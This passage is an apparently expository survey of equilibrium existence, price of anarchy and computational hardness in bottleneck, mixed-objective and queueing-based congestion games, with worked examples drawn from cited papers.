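This example also works if the players can split their demand, because all of it still has to pass over their own link. It therefore contradicts the theorem in Banner and Orda's 2004 report that every equilibrium is optimal when players can split. In their 2007 article, they state instead that the price of anarchy is unbounded whether or not players can split. The 2004 claim holds for clients who divide their demand among side-by-side shops, where all equilibria have the same loads.

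Two players who take pointless detours could agree to stop, so their outcome isn't a strong equilibrium. But strong equilibria can also be inefficient. De Keijzer, Schäfer and Telelis give an example with two players and three resources in *The Strong Price of Anarchy of Linear Bottleneck Congestion Games*.

- The first resource is open only to player 1 and costs 1.
- The second is open to both and costs 1 for a single user or 100 each for two.
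- The third is open only to player 2 and costs 100.

If player 1 uses the first resource and player 2 uses the second, each waits 1. But if player 1 uses the second, player 2 has to wait 100 on either the second or the third. Player 1 could make room without waiting longer but wouldn't gain from it, so no group of players can switch resources in a way that benefits every member. We can make the ratio as large as we like by replacing 100 with a larger number.

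De Keijzer and colleagues proved that if each resource's cost is proportional to its load, the worst ratio for ordinary equilibria is between $m$ and $2m - 1$, where $m$ is the number of resources. For strong equilibria it is between $m - 1$ and $m$, so allowing groups to coordinate at most halves the ratio in general. Coordination helps much more if the players or resources are alike.

| Costs proportional to load | Worst ratio for strong equilibria |
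|---|---|
| No further restriction | between $m - 1$ and $m$ |
| Identical resources | proportional to $\sqrt m$ |
| $n$ players of equal weight | at most proportional to $\sqrt n$ |
| All players have the same options, and either the resources are identical or the weights are equal | 2 |

The busiest resource can end up less congested when players minimize the sum of their costs than when they minimize their highest cost. *Polynomial Bottleneck Congestion Games with Optimal Price of Anarchy* (Kannan, Busch and Vasilakos, 2010) studies players of equal weight whose cost is the sum of the $M$th powers of the congestion on their resources. It compares the congestion on the busiest resource in an equilibrium with the lowest that any outcome could achieve. For $m$ resources, the worst ratio is $m^{1/(M+1)}$ up to a constant factor, whereas it can be proportional to $m$ if players care only about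 their worst resource. With 10,000 resources, these formulas give 100 for $M = 1$ and 10 for $M = 3$, compared with 10,000 for worst costs. In the example with links R and S, a player who adds up costs would have a total of 4 with the detour and 2 without it, so she would give up the detour. Since the players have equal weights, Rosenthal's potential still guarantees an equilibrium.

### Finding an equilibrium

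Harks and colleagues give an algorithm that finds a strong equilibrium of any bottleneck congestion game in which players have equal weights. It starts with a limit of $n$ players, the total number, on every resource, then lowers these limits step by step.

1. Pick the resource that would be most expensive if it were filled up to its current limit, and lower its limit by one.
2. Check whether all the players can still choose sets that respect the limits. If so, return to the first step.
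3. If not, restore the limit. Fix the choices of the players who used that resource in the last arrangement that worked, and continue with the others.

In the example with links R and S, both limits start at 2. The algorithm can lower each to 1 because the players don't need their detours. It can't lower either to 0, so it fixes the players' choices at that point, and each player has a waiting time of 1.

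No group can improve on the result. The first players whose choices the algorithm fixes have the highest cost. If a group including one of them deviates, either their resource stays as full as before or the load on some resource exceeds its limit. In both cases, some member of the group uses a resource that costs at least as much as the highest cost before the deviation, so that member doesn't gain. The same reasoning then applies to the remaining players.

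With $m$ resources, the algorithm repeats the check in the second step at most $nm$ times, so its speed depends on how hard each check is. If all players travel between the same two points, the check is a flow problem that can be solved in polynomial time. The same is true if each player's sets are the bases of a matroid. But Harks and colleagues proved that finding a strong equilibrium is NP-hard in networks where players travel between two different pairs of points.

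Even in the two easy cases, where the algorithm finds a strong equilibrium quickly, it is NP-hard to decide whether any group could improve on a proposed outcome. Ordinary equilibria can also be hard to reach. In some games where all players have the same options, every sequence of improving moves from certain starting points is exponentially long, and finding any pure equilibrium is PLS-complete, as is finding an exact equilibrium of the even-split facility game. This remains true if players move only when they can reduce their cost by a large constant factor. Harks, Klimm and Möhring also show that it is NP-hard to decide whether a routing game has an equilibrium in which no player's cost exceeds a given amount, so the best equilibrium may be hard to find even though it always exists.

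When costs are summed, even deciding whether an equilibrium exists can be hard. Milchtaich proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network game with unequal weights has a pure equilibrium, even with only two players. With equal weights, a pure equilibrium always exists, but deciding whether a strong equilibrium exists is NP-hard, even with two players.

These problems become easier if there are few resources. With equal weights, a player can work out her best reply just from how many players use each resource. Soundy, Irfan and Chan (2025) use this fact in *Pure Nash Equilibrium and Strong Nash Equilibrium Computation in Additive Aggregate Games*. With $n$ players and $m$ resources, there are at most $(n+1)^m$ possible lists of these numbers, and their algorithm checks whether the players' best replies could produce each one. For any fixed number of resources, it finds a pure equilibrium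 under summed costs in polynomial time, and a related algorithm checks whether a given outcome is a strong equilibrium.

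## Mixing the two objectives

Players who share a network may have different objectives. For someone playing an online game, the delays on all the links of her route add up, while someone streaming a film needs bandwidth, which depends on the worst link. When all players have equal weights, an equilibrium always exists if they all sum their costs or if they all care only about their worst cost. But a game with one player of each kind may have no equilibrium.

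*Congestion Games with Mixed Objectives* (Feldotto, Leder and Skopalik, 2018) gives an example with two players of equal weight. The resources $r_1$ to $r_6$ cost 6, 2, 2, 2, 4 and 3 when one player uses them, and twice as much to each player when both do. Player 1 minimises the highest cost among the resources she uses, and can use either $r_1$ or $r_2$ to $r_5$. Player 2 minimises the sum of her costs, and can use either $r_2$ to $r_4$ or $r_5$ and $r_6$.

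| Player 1 uses | Player 2 uses | Player 1's worst cost | Player 2's sum | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $r_1$ | $r_2, r_3, r_4$ | 6 | 6 | Player 1 to $r_2, r_3, r_4, r_5$ |
| $r_2, r_3, r_4, r_5$ | $r_2, r_3, r_4$ | 4 | 12 | Player 2 to $r_5, r_6$ |
| $r_2, r_3, r_4, r_5$ | $r_5, r_6$ | 8 | 11 | Player 1 to $r_1$ |
| $r_1$ | $r_5, r_6$ | 6 | 7 | Player 2 to $r_2, r_3, r_4$ |

These are the only four outcomes, so the game has no equilibrium. Player 1 doesn't mind using many resources as long as the wait at each is short, but doing so doubles all three of player 2's waiting times. Player 2 would rather share one resource with a long wait, which is worse for player 1.

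If both players cared only about their worst cost, the second row would be an equilibrium, because moving would raise player 2's cost from 4 to 8. If both summed their costs, the first row would be an equilibrium, because switching from $r_1$ to the four resources would raise player 1's cost from 6 to 16. The first row would also be an equilibrium if the players swapped objectives.

Feldotto and colleagues let each player combine the two objectives. Every resource $r$ has a latency cost $\ell_r$ and a bottleneck cost $e_r$, which reflects its lack of bandwidth. Neither cost falls as more players join. A player who uses the set $S_i$ minimises

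$$\alpha_i \sum_{r \in S_i} \ell_r + (1-\alpha_i)\max_{r \in S_i} e_r ,$$

where $\alpha_i$ is between 0 and 1. In the example, the two costs of each resource are equal, $\alpha_1 = 0$ and $\alpha_2 = 1$. The same four moves are still improvements whenever $\alpha_1$ is below 1/6 and $\alpha_2$ is above 4/5, so the cycle doesn't need players with pure objectives. (These limits are a calculation from the costs above, not a published result.)

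### When everyone uses the same mixture

Giving all players the same $\alpha$ does not solve the problem. Feldotto and colleagues show this with another two-player game, in which $\alpha = 1/2$ for both players and the two costs of each resource are again equal.

| Resource | Cost with one user | Cost with two users |
|---|---|---|
| $r_1$ | 32 | 64 |
| $r_2$, $r_3$ | 14 | 28 |
| $r_4$, $r_5$ | 20 | 32 |

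Player 1 uses either $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_4$ or $r_1$, $r_3$ and $r_5$. Player 2 uses either $r_2$ and $r_5$ or $r_3$ and $r_4$. In every outcome they share exactly one resource. Player 2's costs on its two resources are 28 and 20 if the shared resource is $r_2$ or $r_3$, and 32 and 14 if it is $r_4$ or $r_5$. Player 1 has the same two costs, plus 32 for $r_1$.

Player 2 prefers costs of 28 and 20 to costs of 32 and 14, because (48 + 28)/2 = 38 is less than (46 + 32)/2 = 39. Player 1's worst cost is 32 in both situations, so she prefers the one where Player 2 has 32 and 14, because her own sum is then 55 instead of 56. Either player can switch between the two situations by changing her set, so they never reach an equilibrium.

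With these numbers, there is no equilibrium for any common $\alpha$ strictly between 0 and 2/3. For a larger $\alpha$ below 1, we can bring the two sums closer together so that the worst cost still determines player 2's choice. An equilibrium is therefore guaranteed only at $\alpha = 0$ and $\alpha = 1$, much as the facilities' game has a guarantee only at the two extremes of $t$.

The mixture fails because adding the same cost to both lists can reverse a player's preference. A player with $\alpha = 1/2$ prefers (28, 20) to (32, 14), but after a cost of 32 is added to each list, the player prefers (32, 32, 14) to (32, 28, 20). This can't happen with sums, since the extra cost raises both sums equally. It can't happen with worst costs either, because an extra cost can turn a preference into a tie but can't reverse it.

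Kukushkin (2019), in *Quasiseparable aggregation in games with common local utilities*, proved that any reversal of this kind allows a game without an equilibrium, if the cost of a resource may rise or fall as more players use it. His construction has two copies of a group of resources. Each of the two players must choose one copy, and one player also always uses some private resources. The costs make one player want to share a copy and the other want to avoid sharing, like Ann and Bob with their two shops. The construction works without the private resources if the two players rank some pair of cost lists in opposite orders.

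### Single resources and matroids

An equilibrium always exists if each player uses only one resource. A player's cost at resource $r$ is then $\alpha_i \ell_r + (1-\alpha_i)e_r$, which we can treat as her own cost function. Igal Milchtaich proved in 1996 that equal-weight players who each choose one resource always have an equilibrium, even if their cost functions differ.

However, the players may not reach an equilibrium by making improving moves. Feldotto and colleagues give an example with three players and three resources, where each player can use two of the resources. Two players care only about latency and one cares only about the bottleneck cost. The game has two equilibria, and in both of them each player has a resource to herself, but a sequence of six improving moves can bring the players back to where they started. From any outcome, some sequence of best replies leads to an equilibrium,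 but the players may not follow it.

An equilibrium can also be guaranteed when players need several resources, if each player's allowed sets are the bases of a matroid. A player can then get from any allowed set to any other by swapping one resource at a time. For example, a player may need one server from each of several groups. Player 1's sets in the first example don't qualify, because all bases of a matroid have the same size and she can use either one resource or four.

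In a matroid, a set with the lowest sum also has the lowest worst cost. To prove this, suppose a set $B$ has the lowest sum, but another set $B'$ has a lower worst cost.

1. The most expensive resource in $B$ costs more than anything in $B'$, so it isn't in $B'$.
2. The player can replace it with some resource from $B'$ and get another of her sets.
3. The replacement is cheaper, so the new set has a lower sum than $B$, which is impossible.

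A choice that minimizes a player's worst cost may not minimize the sum of their costs. Suppose a player must choose one server from a pair costing 1 and 2, and another from a pair costing 5 and 7. Choosing 1 and 5 gives the lowest sum, 6, and a worst cost of 5. Choosing 2 and 5 gives the same worst cost but a sum of 7.

This lemma gives two cases in which a matroid game with equal weights has an equilibrium.

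- Every player has a pure objective, so each $\alpha_i$ is 0 or 1. We can replace each worst-cost player with one who sums her bottleneck costs. All players now sum, although their cost functions differ. Ackermann and colleagues proved that matroid games of this kind have an equilibrium. By the lemma, the worst-cost players are also minimising their worst costs there.
- The bottleneck cost is the same nondecreasing function of latency on every resource. The set with the lowest sum of latencies then also has the lowest worst bottleneck cost, so it is best for every $\alpha_i$. An equilibrium among players who sum their latencies is therefore an equilibrium of the mixed game.

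In the second case, the players reach an equilibrium after a polynomial number of best replies if each player always chooses a best reply that keeps as many of her current resources as possible.

If neither condition holds, even a matroid game may have no equilibrium. Feldotto and colleagues give an example in which both players have $\alpha = 1/2$. Player 1 needs any three of $r_1$ to $r_6$, and player 2 needs any two of $r_4$ to $r_7$. The table lists each resource's cost with one user, which doubles with two users.

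| Resource | Latency cost | Bottleneck cost |
|---|---|---|
| $r_1$, $r_2$, $r_3$ | 0 | 200 |
| $r_4$, $r_5$ | 20 | 50 |
| $r_6$ | 8 | 80 |
| $r_7$ | 0 | 160 |

If player 2 uses $r_4$ and $r_5$, player 1's best reply is $r_4$, $r_5$ and $r_6$, which gives her a cost of 94, compared with 100 for the first three resources. Player 2 then moves to $r_6$ and $r_7$, which lowers her cost from 90 to 88 but raises player 1's to 108. Player 1 returns to the first three resources, which lowers her cost to 100. Player 2 then returns to $r_4$ and $r_5$, which lowers her cost from 84 to 45. The lemma doesn't help here because $r_6$ has a lower latency than $r_4$ but a higher bottleneck cost.

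Deciding whether a matroid game with mixed objectives has an equilibrium is NP-hard, even if all players have the same $\alpha$. Feldotto and colleagues start from the problem of finding an independent set of $k$ vertices in a graph, as Krogmann and colleagues did for the facilities' game. Each vertex becomes a player who can use one resource for each of her edges. She uses these edge resources if no neighbour shares any of them. Otherwise she prefers a set of alternatives that is slightly worse than unshared edge resources and includes a resource common to all the vertex players. The players who use their edge resources therefore form an independent set.

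The proof then connects these players to the seven-resource game, with the bottleneck cost of $r_7$ reduced to 80 per user. One extra player chooses between the common resource and $r_7$. If at least $k$ vertex players can keep their edges, the common resource has room for her, and player 2 settles on $r_6$ and $r_7$ at a cost of 44, compared with 45 for $r_4$ and $r_5$. If fewer than $k$ can keep their edges, the extra player moves to $r_7$. Any player who joins her has a bottleneck cost of 160, as in the original example, so players 1 and 2 never settle.

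### How close to an equilibrium

In the second row of the first example, player 1 cannot improve, and player 2 can only reduce her cost from 12 to 11, a factor of about 1.09. The game with a common mixture is even closer to having an equilibrium, since player 1's cost reduction from 56 to 55 is less than 2%.

Other games are much less stable. Feldotto and colleagues constructed one with ten players and straight-line costs in which some player can always reduce her cost from 3 to 1. Eight players care about latency and two about bottleneck costs. The latency players form two groups of four, and the two bottleneck players always crowd the same resources in one of these groups. Either a member of that group gains by moving away, or all four have already moved and one of the bottleneck players gains by switching to the opposite pattern.

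Let $d$ be the largest number of resources that any player can use. Feldotto and colleagues prove that an outcome exists in which no player can gain by more than the following factors.

| Restriction on the game | Factor |
|---|---|
| Matroid strategy sets | $d$ |
| The same $\alpha$ for all players | $d$ |
| Equal latency and bottleneck costs on each resource | $\sqrt d$ |
| Both the same $\alpha$ and equal costs | $d/(1+\alpha(d-1))$ |

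The factor $\sqrt d$ comes from a game in which each player minimises the sum of her squared costs, which has an equilibrium because it has Rosenthal's potential. Let $Q$ be the square root of a player's sum of squares. Her ordinary sum is between $Q$ and $\sqrt d\,Q$, and her worst cost is between $Q/\sqrt d$ and $Q$. At equilibrium she cannot reduce $Q$ by moving, so she cannot reduce her sum, her worst cost, or any mixture of the two by more than a factor of $\sqrt d$.

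### From the sum to the maximum through powers

Taking powers gives another way to move between the objectives. Feldotto, Leder and Skopalik (2017), in *Congestion Games with Complementarities*, studied players who minimise the $L_p$ norm of their costs,

$$\Big(\sum_{r \in S_i} c_r^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p},$$

where $c_r$ is the cost of resource $r$ and $p$ is at least 1. For costs of 3 and 4, the norm is 7 at $p = 1$, 5 at $p = 2$ and about 4.02 at $p = 10$. It approaches the worst cost, 4, as $p$ grows.

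If all players have equal weights and the same $p$, an equilibrium always exists. Taking the final root doesn't change how a player ranks her options, so we can replace each resource's cost with its $p$th power and treat the players as minimising an ordinary sum, to which Rosenthal's potential applies. The players can therefore move gradually from the sum to the maximum and still be guaranteed an equilibrium, provided they all change $p$ together. A weighted average of the sum and the maximum doesn't have this guarantee, even if all players use the same weighting, because no rescaling of the individual costs turns the average into a sum.

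The guarantee fails for any two different values of $p$. Suppose player 1 has $p = 1$ and player 2 has $p = 3$. Each chooses between two sets of three resources, arranged so that in every outcome they share either two fast resources or one slow one. A resource causes no delay when only one player uses it. When both players use it, a fast resource delays each player by 1 and a slow one by $\sqrt2$, about 1.41.

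| Shared resources | Player 1's cost ($p=1$) | Player 2's cost ($p=3$) |
|---|---|---|
| Two cheap | 2 | $2^{1/3} \approx 1.26$ |
| One expensive | 1.41 | 1.41 |

Player 1 prefers to share one resource and player 2 prefers to share two. Each can always get the overlap she prefers by switching sets, so there is no equilibrium.

If the players' values of $p$ range from $p$ to $q$, some outcome leaves no player able to improve by more than a factor of

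$$d^{\,\frac12\left(\frac1p-\frac1q\right)} .$$

For $p = 1$, $q = 3$ and $d = 8$, this factor is 2. Feldotto and colleagues prove the result by giving everyone a compromise exponent $z$, where $1/z$ is the average of $1/p$ and $1/q$. The $L_z$ norm of a list of $d$ costs differs from each of the $L_p$ and $L_q$ norms by at most this factor. A player who improves by more than this factor under her own norm therefore also improves under $L_z$, which lowers Rosenthal's potential for the $z$th powers of the costs. They also prove that for whole-number exponents no smaller factor is enough for every game, and that deciding whether a smaller factor is enough for a given game is NP-hard. With $p = 1$, the factor approaches $\sqrt d$ as $q$ grows, which matches the bound for mixtures with equal costs.

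In matroid games, players may have different values of $p$. When a set has the lowest sum, its lowest cost is no higher than the lowest cost in any other set, its second lowest is no higher than the other set's second lowest, and so on up to the highest. That set is therefore best however a player combines her costs, as long as her total never falls when one of them rises.

For matroid games in which all players use the same rule, Feldotto and colleagues found an even weaker condition. If replacing one cost with another helps in some lists, it must not hurt in others. A player who minimises the gap between her highest and lowest cost violates this condition. If her other cost is 5, replacing a cost of 1 with 4 reduces the gap from 4 to 1, but if her other cost is 0, it raises the gap from 1 to 4. For any rule that violates the condition, some two-player matroid game has no equilibrium.

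### Unequal weights in matroid games

*Pure Nash Equilibria in Weighted Congestion Games with Complementarities and Beyond* (Takazawa, 2024) extended the existence result to players with unequal weights. All players must use the same rule, the rule must meet the condition on replacing one cost by another, and all the players' sets must have the same size. The cost of a resource may depend on which players use it, as long as adding a player never lowers it.

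The proof first shows that a player who can improve can do so by swapping a single resource. Suppose she can improve by leaving $S$, and let $S'$ be an improving choice that adds as few new resources as possible. If $S'$ adds two or more, a stronger version of the matroid property gives a resource $e$ in $S$ and a resource $f$ in $S'$ that can be swapped between the two sets, with both resulting sets still available to her.

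1. The set $S$ with $f$ in place of $e$ adds fewer new resources than $S'$, so it can't be an improvement on $S$. Replacing $e$ with $f$ therefore doesn't help.
2. The set $S'$ with $e$ in place of $f$ also adds fewer new resources than $S'$, so it is no better than $S$ and therefore worse than $S'$. Replacing $e$ with $f$ in this set does help.
3. The rule doesn't allow the same replacement to help in one list and not in another when it meets the condition above, so $S'$ adds only one new resource.

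(The third step uses the fact that a replacement that never helps in one direction may still be neutral in some lists. Here the first list shows that $f$ ranks no better than $e$, while the second shows that it ranks strictly better.)

After a single swap, the new resource ranks better than the old one did before the move. The old resource doesn't get worse when the player leaves, and no other resource changes. So the list of resource costs, sorted from worst to best with ties broken by the number of users, falls with every such swap. This gives a lexicographic potential for summed costs with unequal weights. It doesn't work on Milchtaich's network, where a driver has to change several links at once.

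For rules under which a higher cost never helps a player, the existence of an equilibrium also follows from the theorem of Ackermann and colleagues on weighted players who sum their costs, because the set with the lowest sum is best under all such rules. Takazawa's proof also covers rules under which a higher cost can help. Takazawa also shows that matroid games with weighted players and mixed objectives have an equilibrium if the bottleneck cost is the same nondecreasing function of latency on every resource.

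### Which rules are necessary

Without restrictions on the players' sets, very few rules for combining costs guarantee an equilibrium. *Congestion Games Revisited* (Kukushkin 2004; journal version 2007) proves this for games in which players choose sets of resources and the cost of a resource depends only on how many players use it. The theorem considers rules under which a player's total changes continuously with her costs and rises strictly whenever any one of them rises. If such a rule guarantees an equilibrium in every game of this kind, it must be a sum, apart from a rescaling of the costs or the total.

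The $L_p$ norms with a common finite $p$ fit this theorem, because ranking options by such a norm means ranking them by a sum of $p$th powers. A weighted average of the sum and the worst cost meets the two assumptions but isn't a rescaled sum, so some games with this objective have no equilibrium.

Kukushkin (2014), in *Strong equilibrium in games with common and complementary local utilities*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion, that players must care only about their worst cost. The paper has players maximise their lowest utility, which is the same objective with the signs reversed. Kukushkin's theorem requires every game to have an equilibrium that is also weakly Pareto optimal, meaning that no other outcome is better for all players. It makes the following assumptions.

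- Each additional user makes a resource strictly more costly for the others.
- A player's total changes continuously with her costs and rises if all of them rise. It need not rise if only some do.
- The costs can take any value in an interval. Kukushkin notes that the answer is unknown if they must be whole numbers.
- Players may use different rules for different sets, but at most one of these rules applies to sets with a single resource.

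Under these assumptions, every rule must depend only on the worst cost. Any two rules must also either give the same total for the same worst cost or have totals that never overlap. If the totals never overlap, a player prefers one kind of set to the other whatever the costs. Conversely, rules that meet these conditions guarantee a strong equilibrium.

Kukushkin proves necessity by constructing, for any other rule, a small game that either has no equilibrium or has one that is worse for everyone than another outcome. When Ann and Bob sum their costs, the prisoner's dilemma with their links has an equilibrium that is worse for both of them than another outcome.

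The two theorems don't conflict, because they concern different guarantees and different rules. The 2007 theorem doesn't rule out the worst cost, because it covers only rules that strictly increase in every cost, and raising a cost that isn't the highest may leave the worst cost unchanged. Sums meet the assumptions of the 2014 theorem about rules but don't always give a weakly Pareto optimal equilibrium. The table applies when players have equal weights and resources become more costly as more players use them.

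| Rule used by all players | Strictly increasing in every cost | Always an equilibrium | Always a weakly Pareto optimal equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Yes | Yes | No |
| $L_p$ norm with a common finite $p > 1$ | Yes | Yes | No |
| Worst cost | No | Yes | Yes |
| Average of sum and worst cost, $0<\alpha<1$ | Yes | No | No |

The last column depends on the requirement that users hurt each other. Kukushkin gives a two-player game in which resources become more valuable when both players use them, and each player cares only about her least valuable resource. In the only equilibrium, each player gets 1, although both could get 2.

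In *Rosenthal's potential and a discrete version of the Debreu–Gorman Theorem*, Kukushkin (2014) explains what sums and worst costs have in common. Rosenthal's potential adds up each resource's costs with one user, two users and so on up to the current number. If players care about their worst cost, we can instead sort these costs from highest to lowest, and every improving move lowers the list lexicographically. A player's move replaces her old costs in the list with her new ones and leaves the rest unchanged. The method therefore works whenever adding the same entries to two lists doesn't reverse their order, a condition the weighted average violates.

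If the costs can take only finitely many values, every ordering of lists compares one sum first, then uses a second sum to break ties, and so on, provided that it meets this condition, ignores the order of the entries and ranks single costs normally. Comparing lists sorted from highest to lowest has this form, because we can first compare how many entries have the highest possible cost, then how many have the next highest. The same type of potential therefore covers both objectives, but only summing guarantees an exact potential, as Kukushkin (2017) proved in *Inseparables*.

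The two objectives can also be combined without losing the equilibrium. In the 2019 paper, Kukushkin considers players who multiply the values of their resources if all are positive, and otherwise care only about the lowest. Multiplying positive values ranks them the same way as adding their logarithms, so each player in effect uses a sum when all values are positive and the worst value otherwise. A potential exists because the players use a single ordering that puts the nonpositive values first and uses the product only to break ties. Kukushkin leaves open whether every rule that guarantees an equilibrium must fit an ordering of this kind.

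## Queues with random arrivals

In the facility game, the waiting time at a facility equals its load. In many real queues, jobs arrive one at a time at random moments, so a queue builds up whenever several arrive close together, even if the server is fast enough on average. Delays grow very quickly as the server nears capacity.

The simplest standard model of a queue with random arrivals is the M/M/1 queue. Jobs arrive at an average rate of $\lambda$ per unit of time, and the chance of an arrival in the next moment doesn't depend on when earlier jobs arrived. One server completes jobs at an average rate of $\mu$ while it is busy, and the chance that it finishes a job in the next moment doesn't depend on how long the job has already taken. The two Ms stand for this lack of memory, and the 1 stands for the single server.

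To find the mean delay, let $p_n$ be the fraction of time that $n$ jobs are present. Over a long period, the number of jobs rises from $n$ to $n+1$ as often as it falls back, so $\lambda p_n = \mu p_{n+1}$. Each fraction is therefore $\lambda/\mu$ times the one before, which makes the mean number of jobs present $\lambda/(\mu-\lambda)$. By Little's law, this number equals the arrival rate times the mean time a job spends in the system. That time, including service, is therefore

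$$T(\lambda) = \frac{1}{\mu - \lambda} \qquad \text{for } \lambda < \mu .$$

If $\lambda$ reaches $\mu$, the queue grows without limit and we treat the delay as infinite. A server with a rate of 4 has a mean delay of 0.5 when jobs arrive at a rate of 2, a delay of 1 at a rate of 3, and a delay of 10 at a rate of 3.9.

A client's weight is now the number of jobs she sends per unit of time, and a server's load is the total rate at which jobs reach it. Each client assigns each of her jobs to a server at random, with fixed probabilities, so the arrivals at every server remain memoryless.

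With the maximum objective, a client minimises the largest mean delay among the servers she uses. A single job's delay has no upper limit, and if a server handles jobs in order of arrival, about 5% of them take more than three times its mean delay. With the total objective, she minimises the average number of her jobs in the system, again by Little's law.

### One client and two servers

Suppose one client sends 3 jobs per unit of time to two servers, with rates of 4 and 2.

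| Objective | Jobs to fast server | Jobs to slow server | Delay at fast server | Delay at slow server | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 2.0 |
| Total | 2.243 | 0.757 | 0.569 | 0.805 | 1.886 |

When waiting times equal loads, a client with no competitors divides her demand equally, whether she minimizes her maximum or her total waiting time. Here the two objectives lead her to different divisions because the servers differ in speed. If delays are equal, sending one more job per unit of time to either server would lengthen its mean delay by the same amount, but this would slow down 2.5 of her jobs per unit of time at the fast server and only 0.5 at the slow one. She can therefore lower her total waiting time by moving some jobs to the slow server.

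There is a simple rule for the best split. Let $a$ be the capacity that other clients leave at a server, so that sending $\sigma$ jobs there costs her $\sigma/(a-\sigma)$. Her marginal cost is

$$\frac{a}{(a-\sigma)^2}.$$

Under the total objective, a player equalizes the marginal total waiting time across the servers she uses, so she leaves spare capacity at each in proportion to $\sqrt a$, where $a$ is the server's capacity. Under the maximum objective, she leaves the same spare capacity at each. In the example, the two servers have 3 units of spare capacity in total. She leaves 1.757 at the fast server and 1.243 at the slow one under the total objective, and 1.5 at each under the maximum objective. She starts to use the slow server when her demand exceeds about 1.17 under the total objective and 2 under the maximum objective.

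### Several clients with the total objective

Rosen (1965), in *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games*, proved that an equilibrium exists if each player's payoff is suitably concave in her own choice. A cost must instead be convex, which means that a weighted average of two divisions never costs more than the same weighted average of their costs. The M/M/1 cost is convex because the marginal cost $a/(a-\sigma)^2$ rises with $\sigma$.

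Because delays become infinite at capacity, applying Rosen's theorem takes an extra step. Suppose every client can use every server and the servers' combined capacity exceeds the combined demand. Some server then always has at least an average share of the spare capacity, which puts an upper limit on a client's marginal cost there. No client would use a server so close to capacity that her marginal cost exceeded this limit. We can therefore replace the steepest part of each delay curve with a straight line, which is finite everywhere, and apply the theorem. The equilibrium doesn't reach the part we replaced, so it is also an equilibrium of the original game.

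Rosen also proved that the equilibrium is unique under a stricter condition, but M/M/1 queues don't always meet it. Orda, Rom and Shimkin (1993), in *Competitive Routing in Multiuser Communication Networks*, showed that it fails for a queue that two clients can fill almost to capacity. They proved uniqueness for parallel links directly, under these conditions:

- A client's cost on a link depends only on her own flow and the total flow, and rises with each.
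- Her marginal cost on the link also rises strictly with each.

With M/M/1 delays, the marginal cost is $1/(\mu-\ell) + \sigma/(\mu-\ell)^2$, where $\ell$ is the load, so both conditions hold below capacity. The earlier contradiction argument for side-by-side facilities still works, because it relies only on marginal costs rising in this way. Uniqueness can fail in more general networks, and Orda and colleagues give an example with four nodes and two clients whose cost functions differ.

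On parallel M/M/1 links, Orda and colleagues also found that a client with more demand sends at least as much over every link as a client with less, and that each client sends more over a faster link than over a slower one, if she uses the slower one at all. The second pattern can fail if each link's delay is its load plus the M/M/1 delay. In their example, the links have capacities of 201 and 100. A client with 9.53 units uses only the smaller link, where the delay is about 102. A client with 290 units sends 200 of them over the larger link, even though its delay is about 201. Because any increase in delay slows so many of her own units, she cares more about how steeply the delay rises than about how long it is.

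In the next table, several equal clients with the total objective share the demand of 3. The servers still have rates of 4 and 2.

| Number of clients | Load on fast server | Load on slow server | Delay at fast server | Delay at slow server | Combined total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.243 | 0.757 | 0.569 | 0.805 | 1.886 |
| 2 | 2.296 | 0.704 | 0.587 | 0.772 | 1.891 |
| 10 | 2.423 | 0.577 | 0.634 | 0.703 | 1.942 |
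| 100 | 2.490 | 0.510 | 0.662 | 0.671 | 1.992 |
| Limit | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 2.0 |

As clients become smaller, the delays approach each other, a pattern that *Routing Game on Parallel Networks* (2018) studies for parallel links in general. When waiting times equal loads, the maximum objective gives the lowest combined waiting time. But with random arrivals it gives 2.0, which is higher than the total objective gives with any finite number of equal clients. Equal delays put too many jobs on the fast server, and larger clients partly correct this because they count more of the delay they cause.

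Rosen's theorem requires that players can mix their options, so it doesn't cover clients who must send all their jobs to one server. Harks and Klimm (2015), in *Equilibria in a class of aggregative location games*, studied players who each choose one location and a quantity to send there, with queues at several servers as one application. They proved that a pure equilibrium exists if four conditions hold: extra demand from others never helps a player, her marginal gain from sending more falls as her own quantity and the total rise, her payoff changes continuously, and her payoff is the same at every location if the quantities are the same. If any condition fails, there may be no equilibrium, although games with two players don't need the last one.

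### Testing for an exact potential

When delays are straight lines, the clients' game has an exact potential. To test whether M/M/1 delays allow one, suppose there are two servers, A and B, so that client $i$ with weight $w_i$ only has to choose how much to send to A. Call this amount $x_i$ and her cost $C_i$. An exact potential $P$ would have to change with $x_i$ at the same rate as $C_i$. Since the order in which we differentiate $P$ doesn't matter, any two clients would satisfy

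$$\frac{\partial^2 C_1}{\partial x_1 \partial x_2} = \frac{\partial^2 C_2}{\partial x_1 \partial x_2} .$$

Monderer and Shapley proved that this condition is also sufficient if it holds for every pair of players at every outcome (Ewerhart, 2017, *Ordinal Potentials in Smooth Games*). The condition applies when each player chooses a number from an interval and payoffs are smooth.

For client $i$ and any other client, the cross-derivative is

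$$T_A' + T_B' + x_i\,T_A'' + (w_i - x_i)\,T_B'' .$$

If delay grows linearly with load, the second derivative $T''$ is zero and every client has the same value. With M/M/1 delays, $T''$ is $2/(\mu-\ell)^3$, so the value depends on how much the client sends to each server.

For example, suppose clients of weight 2 and 1 share the servers with rates 4 and 2. The game has exactly one equilibrium, in which the larger client sends 1.465 to the fast server and the smaller one sends 0.831. The equilibrium exists even though the game has no exact potential, because the clients' cross-derivatives there differ (about 2.02 and 1.43).

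Equal weights don't solve the problem, because the test must hold at every outcome, including those where the clients divide their demand differently. Brun, Prabhu and colleagues (2022), in *The Joint Spectral Radius Approach to the Convergence of Best Response Dynamics*, nevertheless describe the game with $K$ equal clients as an exact potential game, with the function

$$\sum_j \Big( \ell_j T_j(\ell_j) + (K-1)\int_0^{\ell_j} T_j(z)\,dz \Big).$$

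This function depends only on the loads, whereas a client's saving from a move also depends on how many of her own jobs are at each server. It is therefore not an exact potential, but minimising it gives the equilibrium loads in the table above. At $K = 1$ the function equals the client's total, and as $K$ grows the integrals dominate.

The game also has no weighted potential, a weaker kind that changes by the mover's saving times a positive factor fixed for each client. A weighted potential would require the ratio of the two cross-derivatives to be the same at every outcome. The ratio is about 1.41 at the equilibrium, but it is 3.5/1.5, or 2.33, when each client sends 1 unit to the fast server.

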